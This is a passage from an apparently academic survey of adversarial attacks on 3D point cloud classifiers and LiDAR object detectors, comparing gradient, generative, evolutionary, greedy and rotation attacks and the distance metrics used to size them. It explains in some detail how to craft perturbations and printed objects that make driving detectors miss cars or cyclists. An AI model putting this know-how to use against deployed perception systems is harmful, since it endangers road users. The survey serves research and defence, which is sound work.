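where S is the filter. The left-hand term is the loss on the altered cloud, and the right-hand term is the loss on what remains after filtering. A point that the filter deletes can't fool the model in the right-hand term, so the search favours changes that survive. Keeping both terms makes the attack work with or without the filter.

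Deleting a point is an abrupt change with no useful gradient. But the filter leaves the remaining points unchanged, so if the attacker treats the list of deleted points as fixed for one step, the right-hand term has an ordinary gradient with respect to the remaining points. Using this gradient makes JGBA an adaptive attack.

### Limiting the number of changed points

The attacks that shift points usually move hundreds of them. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, look for an untargeted attack that moves as few as possible. They give each point pᵢ a movement eᵢ and a switch aᵢ, which is 1 if the point moves and 0 if it stays:

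pᵢ′ = pᵢ + aᵢeᵢ

The attack then minimises

λ₁ · (number of switches at 1) + λ₂ · D(x, x′) + h(x′)

where h is positive as long as the model still prefers the correct class. A count has no gradient, and finding the exact minimum is intractable in general. Kim and colleagues therefore let each switch take any value between 0 and 1 and replace the count with the sum of the switches. They start each switch at random near 0 or 1, run 250 gradient steps, and keep as unmoved only the points whose switches end at exactly 0. To add points instead of shifting them, they place duplicates on existing points and fix the switches of the original points at 0.

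On ModelNet40, shifting fooled PointNet on 89.38% of objects, moving an average of 36 of the 1,024 points. About half of the moved points were critical, and around 80% were either critical or very close to a critical point, although the method never computes which points are critical. DGCNN was harder to fool. Shifting succeeded on 62.16% of objects and moved an average of 107 points.

Kim and colleagues also ran an untargeted version of Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack. Their version moved 967 points on average and succeeded on 85.9% of objects. The original attack had a harder, targeted goal and still succeeded on 100%, so the lower rate is probably due to the settings, such as the limit of 250 steps.

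Choosing points one by one can miss groups that matter only together. *Less Is More* (Tang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses second derivatives, which measure how moving one point changes the effect of moving another. Its attack, SCP, takes the 256 points with the largest gradients and builds from them a group over which the loss that the attacker minimises is convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction. For such a loss, a weighted average of several movements gives a lower value than the weighted average of their separate values. The paper prints this inequality the other way round, which would describe a loss that curves downwards.

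SCP then moves only the chosen group, using Xiang and colleagues' procedure. It succeeded on 100% of objects, moving 34 points on PointNet and 62 on DGCNN. Part of its advantage over Kim and colleagues' attack may come from a longer search, since SCP runs 5,000 gradient steps and theirs runs 250. Applying SCP's longer search to points chosen by gradient alone would show how much the second derivatives contribute.

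### Per-point weights and adaptive steps

Many fixed-budget attacks use the same step size for every point and every object. An earlier attack, VSA, starts with large steps and gradually shortens them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, adjust the step to each point and to the progress of the search. In their attack WAAttack, point i moves at each iteration by

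−η · wᵢ · nᵢ

where η is the current step size, nᵢ is a direction of length 1 and wᵢ is the point's weight. The weight is the length of the point's gradient divided by the largest single coordinate of the gradient anywhere in the cloud. A point with gradient (0.3, −0.4, 0) in a cloud whose largest coordinate is 1 has a weight of 0.5. With the initial step size of 0.007, it moves by 0.0035.

If nᵢ is the point's own gradient divided by its length, weighting it by wᵢ cancels that division. The movement is then the plain gradient divided by one number for the whole cloud, much like the whole-cloud rule that Liu and colleagues tested in 2019. The choice of that number affects the success rate. On DGCNN, dividing by the largest coordinate gave 99.7%, while dividing by the L2 length gave 93.3% because the steps were shorter, though it also changed the clouds less.

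The attack adapts the step size η to each object. After a trial step, it computes the fall in the loss as a share of the initial loss. If the share is above 0.04, η stays the same. If the share is positive but no more than 0.04, the attack multiplies η by 1.6 to speed up. If the loss has not fallen, it multiplies η by 0.8. A steady fall of 0.04 of the initial loss per step would bring the loss to zero in 25 of the 50 iterations allowed. For example, if the loss falls from 5.0 to 4.9 in the first step, the share is 0.02 and η rises from 0.007 to 0.0112.

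WAAttack combines elements of the two problems. It has a fixed budget of 0.16 per coordinate, but its loss is an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's f, which stops pushing the cloud once the model is wrong by the required margin. Cross-entropy would keep pushing it towards the edge of the budget. If every coordinate used the full budget, the L2 distance would be 8.9, but WAAttack's average on PointNet was 0.18, so the budget had little influence on the size of most changes.

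A second version, SubAttack, moves only part of the cloud at each iteration. It divides the points at random into four subsets and tries one step on each of the 15 possible combinations of subsets. It scores each trial by the fall in the loss minus a penalty for distortion, then moves only the points in the highest-scoring combination. Avoiding distortion also seems to help the attack withstand outlier removal. On a DGCNN protected by an outlier-removal filter, SubAttack succeeded on 98.0% of ModelNet40 objects and JGBA on 97.9%, although only JGBA takes the filter into account.

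SubAttack uses the gradient to decide how to move the points, but it chooses which points to move by trying every combination of subsets. Computing time rises quickly with the number of subsets, since eight subsets have 255 combinations. In tests on DGCNN, going from four subsets to eight reduced the Chamfer distance by about 20% and increased the time per object from 2.0 to 13.8 seconds.

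## How do generative, evolutionary, greedy and random methods find the change?

Attacks often combine methods that surveys list separately in the method column, such as "GAN", "evolution", "greedy", "random" and "gradient". For example, an attack labelled "GAN" may follow the victim model's gradients at every step, and one labelled "gradient" may start from a random guess.

### An autoencoder in the loss

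A perturbation fitted to one classifier rarely fools another, and an autoencoder often removes it by rebuilding the original shape. *AdvPC* addresses both problems by including an autoencoder in the search. The attack looks for point movements Δ that minimise

(1 − γ) · f(F(x + Δ)) + γ · f(F(G(x + Δ)))

where no coordinate may change by more than the budget. F is the classifier, G is the autoencoder and f is Carlini and Wagner's function, which falls as a wrong class gains on the others. The left-hand term is low if the altered cloud fools the classifier directly, and the right-hand term is low if it still does so after the autoencoder has rebuilt it. The weight γ is 0.25 in the main tests. The attack has four steps:

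1. Train the autoencoder to rebuild ordinary ModelNet40 objects, then fix its parameters.
2. Compute the gradient of both terms with respect to Δ, which requires full access to the classifier.
3. Move the points and cut any movement that exceeds the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 200 times from each of two starting points, and keep the best result.

The table shows untargeted attack success rates for point clouds computed on DGCNN with a budget of 0.18 per coordinate. One version of PointNet++ groups points at a single scale, and the other groups them at several.

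| Attack | DGCNN | PointNet | PointNet++, one scale | PointNet++, several scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 100% | 9.2% | 31.2% | 11.2% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 99.6% | 7.2% | 14.0% | 9.6% |
| AdvPC | 94.8% | 19.6% | 64.4% | 46.0% |

These rates include the roughly 6% to 9% of objects that the networks misclassify without any attack, so the lowest rates show almost no effect from the attacks. DGCNN was also the best surrogate. AdvPC transferred 24.9% of the time, averaged over all pairs of networks and ten budgets, compared with 11.5% and 8.9% for the older attacks.

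In a separate test with DGCNN as the surrogate, adding the autoencoder term raised average transfer from 26.2% to 35.6%, but it also increased the L2 distance from 2.12 to 2.40. With the one-scale PointNet++ as the surrogate, the term made almost no difference (7.8% without it, 7.7% with it). When a different, newly trained autoencoder cleaned the clouds before they reached DGCNN, AdvPC still succeeded on 17.2%, compared with 9.2% and 10.0% for the older attacks.

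Li and colleagues list AdvPC under "GAN" and write that it uses a GAN to produce the altered cloud. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains a generator that makes samples against a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. AdvPC has no discriminator, and its autoencoder learned only to rebuild shapes. The appendix to *AdvPC* describes an attempt to add the discriminators of two GANs to test whether a cloud looks natural. Neither could distinguish altered clouds from originals, so the final attack leaves them out. The altered cloud is the original plus Δ, not the autoencoder's output.

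### A generator that alters the cloud in one pass

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *LG-GAN*, do train a generator against a discriminator. Their generator takes a cloud of 2,048 points and a target class, and returns new coordinates for every point. It extracts features of the cloud at four scales and feeds in the target class again at several layers. The training works as follows:

1. Give the generator an object and a target class.
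2. Pass its output to the victim model and to the discriminator.
3. Compute the loss L = L_cls + α · L_rec + β · L_dis.
4. Use the gradient of L to update the generator, and train the discriminator to recognise altered clouds.

L_cls is low if the victim model predicts the target class, L_rec is low if the altered cloud stays close to the original, and L_dis is low if the discriminator classifies the altered cloud as clean. Step 4 needs the victim's gradients. Once training ends, the attacker discards the discriminator and can alter new clouds without access to the victim.

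Training the generator took about eight hours on one graphics card. It then altered each cloud in 0.04 seconds, compared with 40.8 seconds for the point-shifting attack of Xiang and colleagues. On these timings, training saves time only if an attacker alters more than about 700 clouds.

Zhou and colleagues tested targeted attacks on PointNet, with and without two defences. One defence deletes 60% to 90% of the points at random, and the other, DUP-Net, removes outliers and then fills in new points.

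| Attack | No defence | Random deletion | DUP-Net | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, L2 version | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.006 |
| LG-GAN without the discriminator | 97.1% | 85.0% | 72.0% | 0.028 |
| LG-GAN | 98.3% | 88.8% | 84.8% | 0.038 |

LG-GAN's discriminator hardly affects the attack's success on the undefended network, but it helps against DUP-Net. The 97% that Li and colleagues list for LG-GAN appears to be the result without the discriminator, and the network isn't a GAN without it.

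LG-GAN's advantage against the defences comes with much larger changes to the clouds. When set to keep the clouds closer to the originals, at a Chamfer distance of about 0.007, it succeeded around 90% of the time. Part of the change is a shift of the whole object, and moving each altered cloud back to the centre reduced success from 98.2% to 82.6%. Against PointNet++, LG-GAN reached only 50.4%, while the attack of Xiang and colleagues reached 100%. Unlike a separate search, which can adapt to each object, a generator has to learn one rule for all objects and targets.

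*AdvPC*'s appendix reports a similar difficulty. Training the autoencoder to output the altered cloud directly produced untargeted errors, but the Chamfer distances were much larger than with a separate search for each object.

Diffusion models, a newer type of generative model, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps to produce a sample such as an image or a point cloud. An attacker can nudge the sample slightly towards a wrong class at each step, so that the result looks natural but is misclassified. Computing an exact gradient requires working back through all the steps, which takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues mention a few diffusion attacks on image models and note that these usually estimate the gradients only roughly.

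### Evolution and annealing

An evolutionary attack needs the victim model's scores but not its gradients. It keeps a set of candidate changes, called the population, and measures how well each one works (its fitness). It then randomly varies (mutates) the best candidates and repeats the process.

Cao and colleagues developed a version of LiDAR-Adv that searches in this way for an object that Apollo fails to detect. Each candidate is a mesh, and its fitness is the negative of the loss in the gradient version. The loss combines the detector's confidence in the object with a penalty for rough or large changes to its shape. The steps are:

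1. Start from five copies of an ordinary cube.
2. Make 500 new meshes by moving the vertices of these five at random.
3. Compute the fitness of each new mesh.
4. Keep the best five and return to step 2, until Apollo misses the object or the attack reaches its step limit.

The search doesn't compute gradients, so it can run on Apollo's real preparation stage despite abrupt steps such as counting points. But an outsider could not easily run it on a car, because the fitness depends on confidence values internal to the software.

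Both versions faced the same 45 combinations of position and orientation:

| Object size | Gradient version | Evolutionary version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 32 of 45 (71%) | 28 of 45 (62%) |
| 75 cm | 23 of 45 (51%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |

The difference for the smaller object is four cases, which could be chance. The gradient version also produced smoother objects. The comparison between the two search methods is unusually fair because both used the same mesh, loss and detector.

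Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAttack*, combine evolution with simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate in order to escape a dead end. Their attack places a few extra points within 0.2 metres of a car, pedestrian or cyclist so that a detector misses or mislabels it. It works in five steps:

1. Create 20 candidates, each a small set of random points near the target.
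2. Build a solid object from each set in software, simulate a LiDAR scan of it and give the result to the detector.
3. Compute each candidate's fitness from the detector's label and score.
4. Choose parents, with fitter candidates more likely to be chosen. Swap parts of their coordinates (crossover), mutate the results and keep the best old and new candidates.
5. Improve the survivors by simulated annealing, then return to step 2.

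As long as the detector still recognises the target, the fitness is 1 − S, where S is the detector's score. Once the target is no longer detected, it becomes

(1 − S) + α/(1 + d₁) + β/(1 + d₂)

where d₁ is the distance from the added points to the target and d₂ the distance between the added points. The attack therefore first looks for any set of points that works and only then makes it compact. If the detector gives the target a wrong label, S replaces 1 − S, since a confident mistake is now better for the attacker.

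Annealing normally accepts a candidate whose fitness is lower by Δ with probability

e^(−Δ/T)

where the temperature T falls over time, so bad moves become rarer. *LiDAttack* prints the rule differently. It accepts every candidate that lowers the fitness, although the attack is meant to raise it, and it multiplies by T instead of dividing. These are probably slips in the text. But even the usual rule would do little with the listed temperatures, which run from 300 down to 1.4. A drop in fitness of 0.1 would still be accepted 93% of the time at the end, so this part of the search would be close to random.

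Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three detectors. For KITTI cars in the "easy" category, which are fully visible, the success rates were:

| Added points | PointRCNN | PointPillar | PV-RCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 44% | 23% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | 55% |
| 20 | 90% | 93% | 64% |
| 40 | 98% | 99% | 80% |

The rates were higher for partly hidden cars, which return fewer points. An attack with 20 candidates and 1,000 generations can require 20,000 queries per object, not counting those used for annealing.

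They also printed objects no larger than 20 centimetres on a side. Indoors, these made the three detectors misclassify the target in 75% to 90% of cases, compared with at most 15% for a flowerpot or a box. Outdoors, the attack's success rate on a bicycle about 6.7 metres away stayed above 80% for rotations of up to 6 degrees. It dropped sharply at larger rotations, which expose a different side of the object to the sensor.

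### Greedy removal

A greedy attack takes whichever step looks best at the moment. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, use this idea to delete points, in an attack called iterative salience occlusion:

1. Find the critical points, the ones that affect the network's output.
2. Rank them by importance.
3. Delete them in that order, and check after each deletion whether the attack has reached its goal.
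4. If it runs out of critical points, try another order.

The goal can be any wrong class, a chosen class or a given drop in confidence.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska prove that an attacker can find PointNet's critical points using only queries, if certain weights in the network are not zero. The attacker removes one point, checks whether the output changes, puts the point back and moves on to the next. A cloud of 1,024 points takes 1,025 queries, including one for the full cloud. The victim model must return exact scores, because removing a single point rarely changes the label.

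A purely greedy rule can miss points that substitute for each other. Suppose two neighbouring points on the tip of a wing give almost the same maximum. Deleting either one changes very little because the other takes its place, so both rank low, although deleting both might change the predicted class. Step 4 deals with this in principle, because trying every order will eventually find any set of deletions that fools the network. But even 50 critical points have about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, so no attacker could test them all.

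Li and colleagues list a success rate of 100% for the attack. This rate is hard to interpret without the number of deleted points, because an attacker with no limit on deletions can eventually remove the whole object.

### Random rotations

In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) rotate the object without changing its shape. A rotation is an isometry, a movement that keeps all distances between points the same. Three angles describe any rotation in space, so the attacker chooses three numbers instead of the 6,144 coordinates in each 2,048-point cloud used in these tests.

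Their black-box attack, TSI, chooses the angles by Thompson sampling, a method that tries options at random but favours those that have worked before:

1. Divide the range of each angle into four parts, which gives 64 regions.
2. For each region, keep a count of successes and failures, both starting at 1.
3. Draw a random success probability for each region from the beta distribution with these counts, and pick the region with the highest draw.
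4. Choose random angles within that region, rotate the object and query the victim.
5. Add 1 to the region's successes if the label is wrong, or to its failures if it is correct. Stop after a success or when the tries run out.

A region with counts of 9 and 3 has an average draw of 0.75, so the attack will often choose it. A region with counts of 1 and 1 averages 0.5, but its draws vary widely, so the attack still tries it now and then. The counts carry over from one object to the next, so the attack can find rotations that fool the model in general. The attack needs only labels from the victim.

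The second attack, CTRI, starts from TSI's best rotation. If that rotation doesn't fool the model, CTRI changes the rotation matrix A by gradient descent to minimise

σ(AᵀA − I) + λ · g(PAᵀ)

P is the point cloud, and g is again Carlini and Wagner's function, with the class the model scores second-highest as the target. The spectral norm σ measures how far A is from an isometry. It is 0 for a pure rotation and 0.21 for a matrix that stretches the object by 10% along one axis, since 1.1² − 1 = 0.21. CTRI can therefore distort the object slightly as well as rotate it.

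On ModelNet40, the success rates were:

| Classifier | TSI, 1 try | TSI, up to 10 tries | CTRI, up to 50 gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 92.7% | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| PointNet++ | 83.7% | 95.7% | 98.1% |
| DGCNN | 79.6% | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| RS-CNN | 85.7% | 96.8% | 98.4% |

Li and colleagues give 95% for TSI and 98% for CTRI, which match the lowest figures in the last two columns. It is hard to judge from this small gap how much gradients help, because CTRI had up to 50 random tries before its first gradient step and almost any large rotation fools these models. Zhao and colleagues trained the models only on objects turned about the vertical axis, so the training data included no chairs lying on their sides. They treat a single try as equivalent to a random rotation, and it succeeded on about 80% or more of the objects.

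The two attacks separate once the rotations are small. For PointNet, with up to 100 random tries and 1,000 gradient steps, the results were:

| Largest angle in the random search | TSI | CTRI |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5° | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% |
| 5.6° | 18.0% | 98.2% |
| 2.8° | 5.5% | 95.5% |

The last of these ranges limits only the random search, and the gradient steps can then turn, stretch or skew the object further, although the abstract calls the range "imperceptible". In the test with that range, σ averaged 0.287, which allows a stretch of about 13% in one direction. CTRI therefore gets its high success rate partly from distortions that TSI cannot make.

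Rotations it computed on PointNet fooled DGCNN 80.6% of the time, only slightly more often than a single random rotation, which did so 79.6% of the time. That baseline matters when comparing its high transfer rate with those of the other attacks in this section.

### What the method labels describe

The labels answer at least three different questions. "Gradient" mainly says what information the attacker gets from a model. "Greedy", "evolution" and "random" say how the attacker chooses what to try next. "GAN", where it is accurate, says what produces the altered cloud. Splitting the method column into these three parts gives:

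| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | Information from the victim | Search rule | Label in the survey by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPC | Point movements | Gradients | Gradient descent for each object | GAN |
| LG-GAN | A generator's parameters | Gradients, during training | Gradient descent over many objects | GAN |
| LiDAR-Adv, black-box version | Mesh vertices | Scores | Evolution | Evolution |
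| LiDAttack | A few added points | Scores and labels | Evolution and annealing | Not listed |
| Salience occlusion | Which points to delete | Scores | Greedy | Greedy |
| Saliency attack of Zheng and colleagues | Which points to delete | Gradients | Greedy | Gradient |
| TSI | Three angles | Labels | Random, with learning | Random |
| CTRI | A 3 × 3 matrix | Labels, then gradients | Random, then gradient descent | Gradient |

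"Gradient" is a better label for AdvPC than "generative". Its autoencoder changes the search's objective, but the search itself is the projected gradient descent described in the previous section. A separate note could mention the autoencoder. LG-GAN fits both labels, because a GAN produces the altered point cloud and is trained with gradients from the victim model.

The two attacks that delete points have different labels, although both remove the most important points first. Zheng and colleagues measure importance with gradients, while salience occlusion can use queries instead. The black-box version of the shape-invariant attack combines gradients with a greedy rule, ranking points by a surrogate's gradients and then keeping each move that lowers the victim's score. Li and colleagues label this attack "gradient", but in their section on images they use "greedy" for SimBA, which keeps or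 rejects moves in the same way. They also discuss ITA among the gradient methods in their text but list it under "GAN" in their table.

A single label per attack can't support a conclusion such as "GAN attacks transfer better than gradient attacks". AdvPC and the attack of Xiang and colleagues both follow gradients, so the difference in their transfer rates has to come from something else, such as the autoencoder or the size of the perturbation. A single label is still reasonable for a reader who wants a quick overview, because it names the attack's most distinctive feature and three columns would make a survey table harder to read.

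## How is the size of a change measured?

The distance metric D determines whether an altered point cloud counts as close to the original. A change that is small under one common metric can be large under another, and researchers often use one name for several formulas, so a distance in a table is hard to interpret without its formula.

### Comparing each point with its old position

If an attack only shifts points, every altered point has a known starting position. Let pᵢ be the original position of point i, pᵢ′ its new position and ‖pᵢ′ − pᵢ‖ the straight-line distance between them. The three usual Lp norms are

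L0 = the number of points with pᵢ′ ≠ pᵢ

L2 = √(Σ ‖pᵢ′ − pᵢ‖²)

L∞ = the largest ‖pᵢ′ − pᵢ‖

L0 counts only how many points move, and L∞ measures only the largest movement. L2 combines the number of points that move with how far they move, so different changes can have the same L2 distance. For example, the L2 distance is 0.1 whether a hundred points each move by 0.01 or a single point moves by 0.1.

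Many researchers apply these norms to coordinates instead of points. A point that moves along all three axes then adds 3 to L0 instead of 1. An L∞ limit of 0.18 per coordinate, which several of the attacks above use, allows a point to move up to 0.18 × √3 ≈ 0.31.

All three norms require each point in the original cloud to be matched with one in the altered cloud, so they don't work when an attacker adds or drops points. Xiang and colleagues therefore use L2 only for shifted points. Tsai and colleagues don't use L2 as their distance even for shifted points, because a point cloud has no order. If two points 0.5 apart swap places, the cloud is still the same set of points, but its L2 distance from the original is 0.71.

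### Comparing each point with its nearest neighbour

The Chamfer and Hausdorff distances don't need matched points. For each point p′ in the altered cloud X′, one finds the nearest point p in the original cloud X and squares the distance between them. The Chamfer distance is the average of these squares, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest:

Chamfer = (1/n′) · Σ over p′ in X′ of min over p in X of ‖p′ − p‖²

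Hausdorff = max over p′ in X′ of min over p in X of ‖p′ − p‖²

where n′ is the number of altered points. Because Chamfer is an average, a few distant points hardly raise it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, give this as their reason for adding Hausdorff, which responds to a single outlier. Hausdorff has the opposite gap, since it ignores everything except the worst point.

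These formulas measure distance only from the altered cloud to the original. That suits an attack that adds points, and Xiang and colleagues leave out the other direction because they don't modify the original object. But measured this way, neither distance reflects missing points. If an attacker moved all 1,024 points onto a single original point, both distances would be zero because every altered point would still coincide with an original one. Measuring in both directions accounts for the missing points.

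The squared versions are not distances in the strict sense, because they violate the triangle inequality. For three clouds of one point each, at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from the first to the third is 4, but the squared distances from the first to the second and from the second to the third add up to only 1 + 1 = 2. For this reason Xiang and colleagues write "Chamfer measurement" instead of "Chamfer distance".

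### Two changes, five measures

Two invented attacks on a cloud of 1,024 points show how much the measures can differ. Attack A moves only one point, placing it 0.3 off the surface. Attack B moves every point by 0.01. In both attacks, each moved point is closer to its own starting position than to any other original point.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 1,024 | A |
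| L2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | A |
| Chamfer, one way, mean of squares | 0.000088 | 0.0001 | A |
| Largest shift (L∞) | 0.3 | 0.01 | B |
| Hausdorff, squared | 0.09 | 0.0001 | B |

A is smaller on three measures and B on two. A budget of ten moved points allows only A, while a budget of 0.001 in squared Hausdorff distance allows only B. The three-to-two count doesn't settle which change is smaller, because A and B nearly tie on L2 and Chamfer distance. If B moved each point by 0.009, its L2 distance would be 0.29 and its Chamfer distance 0.000081, and A would be smaller only on L0.

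Real attacks show the same pattern. For example, the label-only attack of Tao and colleagues had a smaller Hausdorff distance but a larger Chamfer distance. Chen and colleagues report Chamfer, Hausdorff and L2 distances side by side for WAAttack, so readers can see such trade-offs.

### One name, several formulas

The Chamfer distance has at least four versions in this literature. Xiang and colleagues average the squared distances in one direction. Wen and colleagues average them in each direction and add the two averages, as does *Hide in Thicket* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2024). Naderi and Bajić add up the squared distances in both directions and treat averaging as optional. *Topo-ADV* uses both directions but doesn't square the distances.

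To apply the two-way versions to attacks A and B, suppose that the point moved in A had its nearest neighbour 0.05 away, and that in B the altered point nearest to each original point is its own shifted copy. The results are:

| Chamfer formula | Source | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of squares, one way | Xiang and colleagues, Tsai and colleagues, *Eidos* | 0.000088 | 0.0001 |
| Mean of squares, both ways | Wen and colleagues, Lou and colleagues, *PWAVEP* | 0.000090 | 0.0002 |
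| Sum of squares, both ways | Naderi and Bajić | 0.0925 | 0.2048 |
| Mean of unsquared distances, both ways | *Topo-ADV* | 0.00034 | 0.02 |

The same change to the same cloud has a Chamfer distance of 0.0001 or 0.2048, depending on the formula. The formula also affects how much larger B's distance is than A's. It is 14% larger with one-way squared distances and almost 60 times as large without squaring, because squaring makes small movements count for much less.

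Averages can also cover different sets of points. For their added clusters, Xiang and colleagues average over only the cluster's points. If a cluster has 32 points, each 0.1 from the object, the average squared distance is 0.01. Averaging over the whole cloud of 1,056 points gives 0.0003, because the original points contribute zeros. The object's scale also matters, because doubling its size multiplies its squared distances by four. Tsai and colleagues compute Chamfer on clouds they have not rescaled to a standard size.

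For Hausdorff, the direction is the problem. Naderi and Bajić describe in words a search for the original point nearest to each altered point, which matches the formula above. Their printed equation runs the other way, from each original point to the nearest altered one:

max over p in X of min over p′ in X′ of ‖p − p′‖²

Suppose an attacker adds one point 0.5 away from an otherwise unchanged cloud. The description in words gives 0.25, but the equation gives zero because every original point is still in the altered cloud, at distance zero from itself. In code that follows the equation as printed, adding points would never increase the measured change.

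Even L2 has two meanings. Xiang and colleagues take the norm over the whole cloud, as in the formula at the start of this section. Wen and colleagues describe the same attack as limiting how far each point moves, which amounts to limiting L∞. A limit of 0.1 per point allows attack B but not attack A, while a limit of 0.1 for the whole cloud allows neither attack.

### Measuring roughness

None of the distances so far depends on how a point moves relative to its neighbours. Attack B moves each of its 1,024 points by 0.01. Every figure for B in the two tables would be the same whether all the points moved in the same direction, which only shifts the object, or half moved outwards and half inwards, which roughens the whole surface.

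Keeping some distances small even gives an attacker a reason to choose rough noise. *PWAVEP* analyses a form of the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, on a graph that links neighbouring points. For perturbations of equal L2 size, the upper bound on this distance is lower when neighbouring points move in opposite directions, because their movements largely cancel out.

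The kNN distance of Tsai and colleagues penalises points that stray from their neighbours. For each point p of the altered cloud, let d(p) be the average squared distance to its k nearest neighbours in that cloud. The measure is

(1/n′) · Σ w(p) · d(p)

where w(p) is 1 if d(p) exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold is another detail that varies. Tsai and colleagues set it at 1.1 times the standard deviation of the d values, while the formula in *Eidos* adds the mean as well and so penalises fewer points. Since the original cloud doesn't appear in the formula, kNN distance is not a distance from anything. *Eidos* treats it as a measure of how natural the altered cloud looks, and an attacker who replaced a chair with a smooth, evenly sampled airplane would score well on it.

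Wen and colleagues do compare the two clouds. Their attack, GeoA3, uses an approximate curvature at each point:

κ(p) = (1/k) · Σ over neighbours q of |⟨(q − p)/‖q − p‖, n⟩|

where n is the surface normal at p and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. Each term is 0 if the neighbour lies level with p on the surface and 1 if it lies directly above or below. The curvature consistency is then

(1/n′) · Σ (κ(p′) − κ(p))²

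with p the original point nearest to p′. For the altered cloud, Wen and colleagues keep the original normals, which they need to compute only once.

Suppose attacks A and B are applied to a flat surface where each point is 0.05 away from all its neighbours. In the rough version of B, half of each point's neighbours move the opposite way.

| Measure | Before | Attack A | B, one direction | B, rough |
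|---|---|---|---|---|
| d at a moved point | 0.0025 | 0.0925 | 0.0025 | 0.0027 |
| κ at a moved point | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Curvature consistency, whole cloud | 0 | 0.00095 | 0 | 0.034 |

The curvature measure separates the two versions of B, which kNN distance barely distinguishes. But it is also an average, so its value is about 36 times smaller for the single outlier in A than for the rough surface in B. It also does not detect points that slide along a flat surface, or objects that change position without changing shape.

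Wen and colleagues therefore minimise Chamfer + 0.1 · Hausdorff + curvature consistency, together with a loss that drives the cloud towards the target class. They tested each of the three measures by leaving it out. Without a defence, the attack on PointNet always succeeded, so they applied an outlier filter that deletes 1% of the points and measured how often the attack still worked. With all three measures, it succeeded in 83.5% of cases. Leaving out Chamfer, the most widely used of the three, lowered the rate only to 82.2%, while leaving out curvature consistency lowered it to 53.9% and leaving out Hausdorff to 24.5%.

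For meshes, Xiao and colleagues measure whether neighbouring vertices move together. If Δvᵢ is the movement of vertex i, their Laplacian loss is

Σ over vertices i, Σ over neighbours q of i, of ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖²

If one vertex with six neighbours moves by 0.3 and the others stay still, the loss is 12 × 0.09 = 1.08, because the sum counts each edge from both ends. If a row of 300 edges along a wing bends so that each vertex moves 0.001 further than the one before, the tip also moves by 0.3, but the row adds only 0.0006 to the loss. Large changes can therefore have a small loss if they are gradual. The loss is zero if every vertex moves by the same amount in the same direction, and like the Lp norms it needs matched vertices. Xiao and colleagues use it both as a penalty during the search and as the distance they report. Their average for shape attacks on DenseNet is 0.00018, which can't be compared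 with any L2 or Chamfer distance.

### Rotations

Turning an object by 10 degrees moves a point at distance 1 from the axis by 0.17. If an attacker turned a whole cloud that way, its L2 distance could exceed that of most attacks described here, although the shape would be unchanged. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the measure σ(AᵀA − I) from the previous section, where A is the matrix that transforms the object. It equals

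the largest value of | ‖Ax‖² / ‖x‖² − 1 | over all nonzero vectors x

This measure is the largest relative change in any squared length. Because it is a ratio, it doesn't depend on the size of the object or the number of points.

The measure also doesn't distinguish a small rotation from a large one, so the angle has to be reported separately. Every exact rotation or reflection scores zero, even one that a viewer would notice at once, such as turning a chair upside down, which moves some of its points by almost the full width of the unit ball. The measure applies only to attacks that transform the whole object with one matrix.

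### What people notice

Researchers generally use these numbers to estimate whether a person would see the change. Wen and colleagues argue that this works less well for point clouds than for images. The patterns in a photograph hide faint noise, but a bare point cloud has no texture or shading, so people judge it mainly by depth and outline and notice stray points.

In a test of GeoA3, 128 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared altered point clouds with the originals. Each trial showed snapshots of an original cloud and two altered versions, one made by GeoA3 and one by the attack of Xiang and colleagues. Participants chose the version that looked more like the original. The order was random, and nobody could do more than 30 trials. Participants chose GeoA3's version in 82.06% of the 1,500 trials.

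This is good evidence that GeoA3's changes are less noticeable than those of the older attack. It doesn't show that they are invisible, because participants had to choose one version even if both looked obviously damaged. To test that, one could show people one cloud at a time, with half of the clouds unaltered, and check whether they identify the altered ones more often than they would by chance.

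The earlier study by Xiao and colleagues tested recognition instead. Participants saw each picture of an altered mesh for two seconds, then chose between the object's true class and the attacker's target class. The 49 participants gave 3,820 answers, of which 99.29% were correct, so the attack had evidently not made the objects look convincingly like another class. This result doesn't show that the changes were hard to notice, because a person can recognise an airplane and still see dents in it.

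Two studies of backdoor attacks come closer to measuring whether people notice a change. Their samples are point clouds altered to poison training data. In *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022), 20 people viewed a mixture of clean and poisoned samples and gave relatively low suspicion scores to those that the attacker had rotated or smoothly warped. Both kinds of change can move many points a long way, so a large L2 distance doesn't imply that people will find a cloud suspicious.

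*Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* (2025) describes a similar test in more detail. Twenty participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a cloud had been modified. They saw ten objects, each from several angles, with one clean reference beside five poisoned versions. All the participants had studied computer science and knew something about computer vision. With this background and the original for comparison, they should notice changes more easily than an ordinary user who sees only the altered cloud.

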